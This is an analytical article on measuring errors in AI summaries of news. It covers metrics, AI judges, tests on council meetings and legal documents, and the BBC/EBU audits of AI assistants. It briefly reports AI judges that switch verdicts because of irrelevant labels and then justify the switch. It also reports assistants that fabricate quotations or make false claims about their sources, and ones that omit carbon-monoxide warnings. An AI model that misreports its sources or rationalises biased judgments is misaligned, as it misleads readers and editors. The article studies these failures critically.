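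Another approach, used by Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) in *CHI*, is to score names, relations and quantities separately and then combine the results. If a summary reports revenue growth of 18% where the source has 12%, only the quantity score should fall, so the editor knows to check the numbers. The categories do not match newsroom errors exactly. If a summary reverses a five-to-four vote, its numbers still appear in the source, so a quantity check could pass it. Similarly, a misattributed quotation can combine a real councillor with words that someone else said. The relation score has to catch both errors. The quantity check also accepts figures within 5% of the original, which is reasonable for a rounded population estimate but not for a vote count.

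CHI's combined score had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of news summaries from 16 systems, the highest of the measures compared, but those ratings averaged consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. With consistency alone, the rating closest to faithfulness, CHI's correlation was only 0.25, behind MiniCheck at 0.35 and CHI's own relation score at 0.51. For individual summaries, CHI's correlation with consistency was 0.08, against 0.38 for MiniCheck. The paper's worked examples are an unreliable guide to the scale because they include name and quantity scores above 0.9, while the printed formulas cannot produce a value above about 0.64 for either.

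CHI's link with consistency may be weak partly because CHI also penalises omissions. Katwe and colleagues give the example of a bank that reports higher revenue but also sets aside $1.5 billion for bad loans because of recession concerns. A summary that includes only the good figures gets a perfect score from MiniCheck, because the source supports every sentence. CHI lowers the score for the missing loan provision, which is useful, but an editor cannot tell from a low CHI score whether the summary invented something or left something out.

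*Focus On Facts* (2026) gives a clearer example of a single score that fails to separate unsupported claims from missing facts. The researchers trained a measure of textual similarity to reward texts for keeping almost all the facts. When they used it to compare news summaries with their sources, its scores had a correlation of 0.02 with expert ratings of consistency, compared with 0.21 for the model they had started with. They suggest that the measure gave low scores to faithful summaries because they were short, as summaries have to be.

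Combining precision and recall into one score can hide a false quotation, as the council example shows. A standard way to combine them is their harmonic mean, known as F1. Summary A, which is accurate but omits 12 of the 20 facts, gets 57%. Summary B, which contains the false quotation, gets 78%.

### Tests of which facts are critical

A fact list usually depends on somebody's opinion of what matters. Kim, Lee and Lee proposed a test in 2026 that depends instead on what the reader does. According to Cahyono's *Remembered as Brief* (2026), the test counts a fact as critical if removing it reverses a decision made by a language model that stands in for the reader. An evaluator gives the model a text, records its decision, deletes one fact and asks again. For the housing scheme, the question might be whether a reporter should write that building can begin. Deleting the soil condition should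 change the answer from no to yes, while deleting the new bus shelter should not affect it.

This lets software run the earlier test for a meaning-changing omission thousands of times. The result still depends on which decision is being tested, so someone has to choose the decisions that count before the test begins. The bus shelter, for example, matters to a reporter who is deciding whether to cover local transport. Deleting facts one at a time can also miss a fact that the text repeats in different words, because the remaining version keeps the decision the same.

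A model standing in for the reader may also know too much. Cahyono studied AI assistants that leave out warnings because they remember users' preferences. In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and the assistant replied "Under an eave or awning" without mentioning carbon monoxide. Some assistants dropped a critical point from most of their answers when their memory contained a preference for brief replies without warnings. Yet when another model played the user and stated a plan, 20–23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every memory condition reported, with or without that preference. Cahyono attributes this to a capable reader filling the gaps from its own knowledge.

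Local news may suit the test better. A language model has learned from training that generators produce carbon monoxide, but it cannot have learned that a particular council attached a soil condition to a particular scheme. Cahyono did not test human readers, who remain the real standard.

Other researchers have applied related ideas to news and political claims. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares the impression a social-media preview (an image with a headline) gives on its own with the impression it gives once the missing context is restored. Standard models often failed to detect misleading previews. Models that reason at length before answering detected more of them but also raised more false alarms. *The Missing Parts* (2025) estimates how far hidden evidence changes the verdict on a factual claim. Adding this step to existing fact-checking systems improved their scores on half-true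 claims by up to 16 points.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) detects omissions by changing one fact in the source and measuring whether a language model then assigns the unchanged summary a lower probability. If the probability does not fall, the summary probably omits that fact. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.825 at detecting omissions, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only read the texts. It shows that a fact is missing, but someone still has to decide whether the fact matters.

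### How far to trust AI judges

Checking hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another language model, known as an AI judge. There is much better evidence that these judges can detect unsupported claims than that they can detect omissions. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a verified note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty copy lower, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.50. Eight judge designs scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 on removed ones. Prompting the judge to consider completeness, running it eight times and using a ten-point scale each helped a little, but not enough to make it useful on a single note.

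The researchers argue that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing to check. They instead have a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. The better of their two versions correctly flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones, which is useful but still misses most omissions. Both versions failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned in passing elsewhere.

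These results come from consultations, which are much shorter than council meetings, and the eight judges had to answer without extended reasoning. A model from another company, whose reasoning could not be switched off, did better on single notes, but it too was much weaker on omissions than on additions. The thresholds that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from commercial products, so a newsroom would have to calibrate a judge on its own material. Human reviewers also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, and the rate was roughly the same for omissions and false statements.

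AI judges can also change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons and then justify the change. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open models pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other, with labels naming the kind of system behind each one. The labels were false at first, and the researchers then revealed the supposedly correct ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76–85% of cases, though the summaries had not changed. Even when a label did not change the verdict, it often changed the explanation substantially.

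Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness and style before deciding made almost no difference. Making them first write notes with quotations, then score from those notes without editing them, helped much more. With that procedure, they changed 5–22% of their verdicts. Part of the gain probably comes from ties. Judges that gave direct verdicts almost never rated two equivalent summaries as equal, while those with fixed notes did so in 82–94% of cases. Tapwal and colleagues measured stability rather than accuracy, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Still, hiding the name of the tool and requiring a quotation before a verdict are easy precautions.

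Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a support rate if errors are rare. Song and colleagues report that FineSurE, running on a 2023 version of GPT-4, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4% on individual sentences, which is the average of its success rates on sound and faulty ones. If a judge had that success rate on both kinds and 50 of 1,000 sentences were faulty, it would flag about 43 of the faulty sentences and 129 of the sound ones. Three-quarters of its flags would be false, and the measured support rate would be about 83% instead of the true 95%. Current models should do better, but the same calculation applies to any judge.

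An evaluator can correct the average by having people check a sample, which gives the judge's detection rate (the share of faulty sentences it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound sentences it flags):

True error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that is (17.2% − 13.6%) ÷ (86.4% − 13.6%), or about 5%. The correction adjusts the overall rate but does not identify which flags are false, so an editor still has to check each one before changing the text.

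### A minimal report

An evaluation of a news summariser should report at least the support rate, recall, the number of misattributions and the severity of the errors. Misattributions need a separate figure because they are often a small share of all claims, so a good support rate can hide them. An evaluator should also count attribution losses and meaning-changing omissions separately. Researchers who study debate summaries also score each speaker separately.

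The table shows such a report for Summaries A and B. In this illustration, B's other unsupported claim only describes the debate as lively, and an editor has graded the missing facts.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Support rate | 8 of 8 claims (100%) | 14 of 16 claims (87.5%) |
| Recall | 8 of 20 facts (40%) | 14 of 20 facts (70%) |
| Misattributions | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution losses | 0 | 0 |
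| Meaning-changing omissions | 0 | 0 |
| Severity of unsupported claims | None | 1 serious (false quotation), 1 mild |
| Severity of missing facts | 3 serious, 9 mild | 1 serious, 5 mild |

The counts matter as much as the percentages, since one more unsupported claim would lower B's support rate by about six points. The report should also say who wrote the fact list and whether they had already seen the summaries. If an AI judge did the checking, readers need its detection and false-alarm rates, separately for unsupported claims and omissions, on a sample that people checked.

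Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If an evaluator checks 300 claims and finds no misattributions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a tool that produces 1,000 claims a week, that would be about ten misattributions. The uncertainty is greater if all 300 claims come from a few meetings, because one mislabelled speaker in a transcript can produce several misattributions.

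## Controlled tests of AI summaries on reporting tasks

Researchers have rarely tested summarisers on the material that reporters give them. Two teams did so in the summer of 2025, using council meetings and a collection of documents about a legal dispute. The error rates they found are for the models of that time, and later tests suggest that recall has since improved much more than the support rate.

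### Council meetings

Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) reports a test that Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, ran with academics, journalists and research assistants. They gave four tools (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro) the minutes and transcripts of local government meetings in Cleveland, Long Beach (New York) and Clayton County (Georgia).

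The team wrote six prompts, three for short summaries of about 200 words and three for long ones of about 500. At each length, one prompt was a simple request, one also asked for plain language and key details, and one listed six questions, such as who spoke and which items the council approved. Because the tools can answer the same prompt differently each time, the team ran every prompt five times, producing 120 AI summaries per meeting. They compared these with human-written summaries, which took three to four hours each to write, while the tools took about a minute.

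Every tool except Gemini produced better short summaries than the human writers. The short AI summaries included more facts and almost no hallucinations, and the simplest prompt gave the most accurate results. The long AI summaries were much worse, with only about half the facts in the human versions and more hallucinations than the short ones. ChatGPT-4o did best overall, with consistently less than 1% of its facts wrong or invented.

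Schellmann's team therefore recommends using the tools for short summaries, with a human fact-check, and having people write anything longer than a couple of hundred words. Reporters who have no time to read a transcript can use a long AI summary as background, but they should expect it to lack important facts and should not publish it.

One half is a rough estimate of recall, because it depends on what the human writers included. The short summaries did better because the team compared them with human versions that also had to leave out most of the meeting, so they weren't necessarily more complete than the long ones. If a human writer fits 25 facts into 500 words, a long AI summary with half of them has 12 or 13, which is probably still more than a 200-word summary can hold.

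### Later tests of meeting summaries

In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations. These included 300 meetings, of which 75 were US city council meetings and 30 were from Welsh and Canadian parliamentary proceedings. The researchers told each model only to summarise the conversation, with no length limit.

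To measure recall, they had a language model list the key facts in each conversation and then review the list. Human experts ruled on the facts it rejected. The lists averaged about 20 facts per meeting. Another model then checked which of those facts each summary contained, and whether the source supported each claim in the summary. The table gives the meeting results for five of the models.

| Model and version | Recall | Sentences containing a key fact | Support rate |
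|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 36.5% | 56.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 34.2% | 58.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 53.9% | 74.4% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.6% | 63.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 80.7% | 63.6% | 98.2% |

At these rates, GPT-4o would report about seven of a meeting's 20 key facts and GPT-5 about 16. GPT-4o was the best tool in Schellmann's test, so her team's warning about missing facts may be too pessimistic for later models. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because GPT-5 was free to write more than 500 words. A larger share of GPT-5's sentences than of GPT-4o's contained a key fact, so the extra length was not mostly padding.

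The support rate hardly changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so a longer summary can contain more unsupported claims even if its support rate is slightly better. A summary with 40 claims would contain about one unsupported claim at GPT-4o's rate, while a summary with 80 claims would contain between one and two at GPT-5's rate. A newsroom that checks every claim would also have twice as many to check in the longer summary.

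Small differences in the support rate are also uncertain because they depend on an AI judge. When Zhou and colleagues compared the judge with human checkers, its balanced accuracy was 87%. That is good enough to show that most claims are sound, but a half-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is safer.

Recall also depends on how much detail the evaluator asks for. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), research assistants listed 133 issues from seven Californian council meetings, and a language model's list matched 102 of them, or 77%. One meeting, in Compton, accounted for 14 of the 31 misses, and several of those were procedural items that the model had merged or left out. Listing issues is easier than reporting the facts about each one. A tool could list the housing scheme, which is enough for an alert, but omit the soil condition that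 a published story would need.

Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Blinded human raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66–90% of cases. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, although GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher on coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so greater length does not explain their higher ratings.

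The five collections in that study included long documents, science news, European Union law and sets of related news articles, and none consisted of council meetings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that short AI summaries beat human ones on other material just because they did in Schellmann's test.

A newer model is not always better at a given newsroom task. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at identifying when, where and by whom a photograph was taken, but the investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out locations from images. The article recommends that newsrooms test each tool on the tasks they care about most.

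### Questions about a collection of documents

The TikTok study by Hagar and colleagues tested how well AI tools answer a reporter's questions about a collection of 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The researchers wrote five questions, ranging from the main arguments for banning TikTok to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

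The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM in July 2025 and ChatGPT, running GPT-5, in August. NotebookLM is a Google tool that finds relevant passages in the user's documents and cites them in its answers. Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (two of 15 responses) for NotebookLM.

The paper's methods section gives 10 responses for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, but its results section reverses the numbers. The 40% rates are the same either way. Other figures in the paper suggest that the methods section is right. The paper reports that five alarming hallucinations made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 hallucinations. Faulty responses averaged 4 hallucinations from Gemini, 3 from NotebookLM and 1.5 from ChatGPT. With six faulty responses from Gemini and four from ChatGPT, those averages give a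 total of 36, but with the numbers reversed they give 31.

About half of the hallucinations were moderate, meaning false but plausible, and about 36% were mild. In one case, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention. Some hallucinations were fabricated quotations, so reporters have to check quotations too.

Most of the errors, however, were overinterpretation, either unsupported descriptions of documents or attribution loss. Some responses used phrases such as "is seen as" without identifying who held the view, a form of attribution loss that can be harder to notice because the sentence sounds cautious. Hagar and colleagues conclude that reporters should check who made each claim, and whether a document argues a point or only mentions it, as carefully as they check names and dates.

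The study is better evidence about the kinds of error than about their frequency. A single researcher annotated every response, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed. NotebookLM's advantage could also be due to chance. If all three tools were equally prone to hallucination, a gap at least this large between NotebookLM and the other two, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time. The study also didn't measure recall, so it can't show whether NotebookLM avoided errors by leaving more out.

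A hallucination rate of 30% of responses is compatible with the rate for ChatGPT-4o in the council test, which was less than 1% of facts. If 1% of claims are unsupported and the errors fall at random, a response with 36 claims has about a 30% chance of containing at least one. The share of facts helps when comparing tools, but an editor deciding whether to publish a summary unchecked needs to know how likely it is to contain any error.

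### When a lost qualifier becomes a false claim

A summariser can produce a false claim just by leaving words out. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the research abstracts and articles they condensed. The researchers tested ten models between early 2024 and March 2025 and looked for three ways a summary could broaden a finding: dropping the reference to a particular group or quantity, changing a past-tense result to the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation.

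In one example, the original text concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the 26 weeks and the placebo, so the claim has no time limit and a reader can't tell what the trial compared the drug with. It also added the word "safe", although the quoted conclusion doesn't mention safety.

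Dropping a qualifier from a scientific finding changes the claim, whereas omitting the soil condition in the housing example leaves a statement that is still true. Suppose a police report says that burglaries in the town centre fell by 8% between June and August, and the summary says that burglary in the town is falling. The summariser has only removed details, but the source does not support the resulting claim. An evaluator should count it as a hallucination, even though an omission caused it.

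The common argument that omissions are tolerable therefore does not apply to words that limit a claim. A checker who only looks in the source for a passage about falling burglaries will find one and may pass the summary. The checker has to check the claim's place, period, group and degree of certainty against the source.

The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested often overgeneralised. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one of the three kinds of broad conclusion. In summaries made in March 2025 with a simple prompt, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Specialists who summarised full medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch did not broaden the findings significantly. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the specialists' summaries.

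Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies usually made broad conclusions more common. The number of medical summaries containing them rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, helped. Newsrooms should therefore test a prompt that asks for accuracy before relying on it.

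These figures overstate the harm to readers because they count every summary whose conclusion went beyond the original, and only some of those would mislead anyone. One summary changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat into a statement that coffee "does not" increase it, a change journalists often make too. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and they say such claims are sometimes necessary for communicating science.

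A summary can also lack a paper's qualifiers because the summariser was given only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. Even so, an accurate summary of an abstract can overstate the paper's findings, so a reporter should give the tool the full text where possible.

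Software can't yet reliably find lost qualifiers. *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a method that detects omissions by changing a fact in the source, used 80 test pairs from meetings, including 24 in which the missing fact was a qualification. Correcting a simpler version of the method for its sensitivity to wording lowered its scores from 0.71–0.78 to about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Does reducing hallucination cost recall?

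Deleting an unsupported claim leaves recall unchanged, because the claim doesn't match any fact on the editor's list. If an editor deleted the two unsupported claims from Summary B in the council example, its support rate would rise from 87.5% to 100% and its recall would stay at 70%. If the tool then used the space for two of the missing facts, recall would rise to 80%. Recall falls when a method for removing unsupported claims also removes supported ones or makes the model leave them out.

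Some models gain recall but lose a little support. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. In meeting summaries, its recall was almost 20 points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason this way, but its support rate was 0.9 points lower. For a meeting with 20 key facts and a summary of 50 claims, R1 would include about four more key facts and about half an unsupported claim more. Two versions of the Qwen3 model, with and without reasoning, showed a similar pattern. In *SAUCE* (2026), a study of summaries of translated conversations, GPT-4o scored highest for faithfulness and a DeepSeek model scored highest for coverage.

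The trade-off between recall and support is not inevitable. Of the 28 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had both the highest recall and the highest support rate on meetings. Its lead in support was tiny, so the safer conclusion is that a newsroom could have gained much higher recall by changing models, without a noticeable loss of support.

A more direct test is to try to make one model's summaries more faithful. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) had a model write several summaries of the same material. Software split them into sentences, scored each sentence for relevance and support, and chose a set that avoided repetition and stayed within a fixed number of sentences. The method works partly because facts from the source tend to recur across the summaries more consistently than invented details do.

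On sets of related news articles, this raised the score of summaries by the small model Llama-3-8B from 60 to 83 on MiniCheck, a tool for checking claims against a source. Word overlap with human-written reference summaries, measured by the simplest version of ROUGE, fell from 39 to 32. The new summaries may have omitted important facts, or they may have used different words or chosen other facts that were just as relevant.

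Human judges compared 100 pairs of summaries of single news articles and preferred the version with the selected sentences in 61 cases and the original in 26. On a five-point scale, average ratings rose from 3.7 to 4.3 for relevance and from 4.0 to 4.5 for consistency with the source. These results are evidence against a large loss of useful content, at least for short news articles. However, only one person judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues did not check the summaries against a list of facts from the source, so the effect on recall remains uncertain. The method also can't restore a fact that none of the original attempts included.

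Newsrooms can also have other models check and correct a finished summary. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested this on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a planted error. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, compared each claim with the start of the article, Wikipedia and web search results, and each scored it from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (fully contradicted). If the two scores averaged above 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, corrected the claim with as few changes as possible.

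The system left all 43 accurate summaries unchanged, so they lost no recall, but it left most of the errors in place. On the faulty summaries, the average factuality score rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100, and over the whole set it rose from 81 to 82. Qwen-Plus both made the corrections and gave the scores. When the researchers replaced it with a Llama model, the system made no edits.

Human raters' average score for factual reliability on 50 of the summaries rose from 3.7 to 4.1 out of five after correction. This rise is hard to explain, because the raters did not know which version was which and the system had changed very few summaries, so most pairs should have received nearly equal ratings. The automatic scores were less favourable, which fits better with how little text the system changed.

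The scoring rule helps explain why there were so few edits. If one model scores a claim as certainly false and the other scores it as certainly true, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim stays. A lower threshold would catch more errors, but the system would also rewrite some accurate claims. A newsroom could avoid those mistaken rewrites by sending claims on which the models' scores conflict to an editor, who can check the source before anything is deleted.

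## Errors in deployed systems: audits of AI assistants and newsroom corrections

In the controlled tests, researchers chose the documents that the models summarised. People who ask an AI assistant (a chatbot that can search the web) about the news usually let it find its own sources, so errors can arise before it starts summarising. Public broadcasters measured how often such answers contain serious faults in two audits. Newsroom corrections cover a different set of errors, those that were published and later noticed. Omissions are common in the audits but almost absent from the corrections, so corrections are a poor guide to which errors AI tools make most often.

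### The BBC and EBU audits

In December 2024 the BBC put questions about the news to four assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. It gave them access to its website for the test and asked them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). In results published in February 2025, BBC journalists with expertise in each topic found significant issues in 51% of the answers they reviewed. The German broadcaster DW reported that almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

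The BBC then repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, which published the findings in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Without knowing which assistant had written each answer, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to extra local ones. The percentages below cover only the shared questions.

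For each criterion, the journalists rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A factual error, for example, counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

| Criterion | What counted as a fault | Answers with a significant fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | The cited source does not support the claim, the answer links to no specific source, or it makes a false or uncheckable statement about where its information came from | 31% |
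| Accuracy | Facts such as names, numbers, dates or the order of events are wrong, or a direct quotation is faulty | 20% |
| Direct quotations | The words do not match the cited source, or somebody else said them | 12% of the 1,053 answers with quotations |
| Context | The answer lacks facts or viewpoints that a non-expert needs in order to understand it | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | The answer presents an opinion as fact or credits it to the wrong person | 6% |
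| Editorialising | The assistant adds a judgement that is not in the cited source and that readers might credit to the broadcaster | 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content |

The percentages add up to more than 45% because one answer can have several faults.

Some faulty quotations were invented, others were altered, and at least one was attributed to the wrong person. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity listed statements under the heading "Key Quotes". It changed the phrase "savage pay cuts", used by the general secretary of the Unite union, to "drastic pay reductions". It also quoted the union and the city council using words that the BBC could not find anywhere. In another answer, ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to President Zelensky, although the article it cited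 named the right speaker.

Of the answers that contained quotations, 12% had a more than minor fault in them, and 40% had a fault if minor ones are included. The 12% is more relevant to a reporter looking for a quotation than the share of all answers with a faulty quotation, which is about 5%, because most answers contained no quotations.

The context figure is the audit's closest measure of omissions. In one answer, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the cited source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Leaving out the number investigated makes a strong finding look weak. The EBU classes this as an omission, although the word "analysed" also makes the statement false.

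### The toolkit's list of faults

Alongside the audit, the broadcasters published the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide for AI companies and newsrooms. It divides the faults into 38 kinds, most of which fit the distinctions drawn earlier. Fabricated quotations, altered quotations and quotations attributed to the wrong speaker are hallucinations. "Failure to adequately signpost opinion" is attribution loss. In the toolkit's example, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

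The toolkit also lists a misattribution error that is a particular risk for the press, in which an assistant attributes an opinion to the news organisation that reported it. When asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, but SVT had only reported other people's criticism. A reporter using AI to summarise press coverage could make a rival newsroom look partisan in the same way.

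Only two of the 38 kinds of error are omissions: a missing detail and a missing viewpoint. The toolkit counts either one only if it makes the answer inaccurate, misleading or less than impartial. In one example, Copilot used an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them. The toolkit has no entry for omitting a relevant fact, such as the bus shelter in the council example, when the answer is still true but less complete.

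For this reason, the 14% is closer to a rate of meaning-changing omissions than a measure of recall. The journalists also judged each answer as a whole, without first listing the facts it should contain. AI judges detect few omissions when they work this way. Experienced journalists probably do better than AI judges on stories their own organisations have covered, but they may still have missed some omissions.

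### What the percentages cannot show

Because the assistants searched for their own sources, the audit mixes retrieval errors with summarising errors. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked what NATO does, Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This matched the 2023 CBC article Copilot used, but Sweden joined in 2024. Measured against that article, the answer contains no hallucination, and the error was using an outdated source. In another case, Gemini found the right source but summarised it wrongly. It said US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking.

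A newsroom that gives a tool the transcript of last night's meeting avoids errors caused by retrieving the wrong documents, but the tool can still misstate what is in the transcript. The EBU did not publish separate totals for these two kinds of error, so its figures don't show how many of the accuracy problems would remain if the assistants had started with the right documents.

Retrieval may also be worse in ordinary use than in the audit, because many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* reports testimony from a McGill University political scientist, who told Canadian MPs that voters could not get the most accurate and up-to-date information from chatbots because Quebec's news outlets do not let chatbots access their content.

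The wording of the broadcasters' questions may have raised the error rate. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a false or uncheckable statement about its sources, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant made such statements in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to requests for a particular broadcaster's material by naming the broadcaster without finding an article. People who don't make such requests might see the problem less often.

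Gemini accounts for 57% of the significant sourcing faults, largely because it often omits links. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing faults falls from 31% to 18%, and the share with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

An answer without links may still be entirely true, but the 45% figure counts it the same as an answer with an invented quotation. Feedback from the journalists did suggest that checking a single answer could take several hours, and that poor sourcing made it harder. Readers also need links to find what a summary omits. But a missing link doesn't damage anyone's reputation, and a newsroom that already has the source document can do without one.

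The 45% is also a share of answers rather than claims. As in the TikTok study, many answers can contain a fault even when the error rate per claim is low, so the figure is not comparable to the support rates in the meeting tests.

The choice of questions affects the result too. Excluding sourcing issues, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A question set with more fast-moving disputes would have produced a higher average.

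The share of answers with a significant issue also varied by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%, on about 120 answers each. Assistants may work better in some languages, but some journalists may also have been stricter than others, despite shared training materials. Project teams checked every significant issue the journalists flagged, which would have removed false alarms but not caught errors the journalists missed.

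Finally, the audit found that the assistants often fell short of broadcasters' standards, but it did not test how often journalists answering the same questions quickly would also fall short.

### How the ranking changes with the error counted

The EBU published its counts for each assistant, so readers can rank the assistants on each kind of error separately. In this table, the figures for quotations and editorialising cover only the answers to which those criteria applied.

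| Significant fault | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy, without quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotations | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion and fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialising | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest answers with significant factual errors. It was also the worst on quotations, so it would have been a bad choice for a reporter who picked it for its factual accuracy and then copied its quotations. Perplexity had the best overall result but got quotations wrong nearly three times as often as Copilot.

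Copilot's results are the most relevant to the common argument. It had the lowest rate of faulty quotations and by far the highest rate of missing context. SVT attributed the missing context to length, since Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four. Copilot also quoted people in only 28% of its answers, compared with 39% for ChatGPT. Like Summary A in the council example, it included less and so had fewer chances to misquote anyone. But its rate of factual errors was about the same as ChatGPT's, so brevity did not make it more accurate in general.

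Whether Copilot or ChatGPT did better depends on how much worse a faulty quotation is than missing context. Per 1,000 answers, Copilot would produce about 233 with significant gaps in context and 12 with faulty quotations, while ChatGPT would produce about 100 and 41. Copilot therefore has 133 more answers with gaps and 29 fewer with faulty quotations. On these two counts alone, Copilot does better only if a faulty quotation is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a significant gap. A reporter who will print the quotations might accept that ratio, but someone reading only to understand an issue probably would not.

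### Changes since the audits

The only direct comparison over time covers the BBC's own questions, with 362 answers in the first audit and 237 in the second. The share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant gaps in context fell from 22% to 13%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of this size. Copilot's context problems stayed at about 24%, while Gemini's dropped from 36% to 5%.

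Two differences between the rounds make the trend uncertain. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which could hide some of the improvement. But the 22 broadcasters had to agree on questions well in advance, so the second round probably included fewer developing stories, which are the hardest for assistants. That could make the improvement look larger than it was.

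These figures are for old products. The second audit tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. According to the EBU's press release for the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the audit team was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026.

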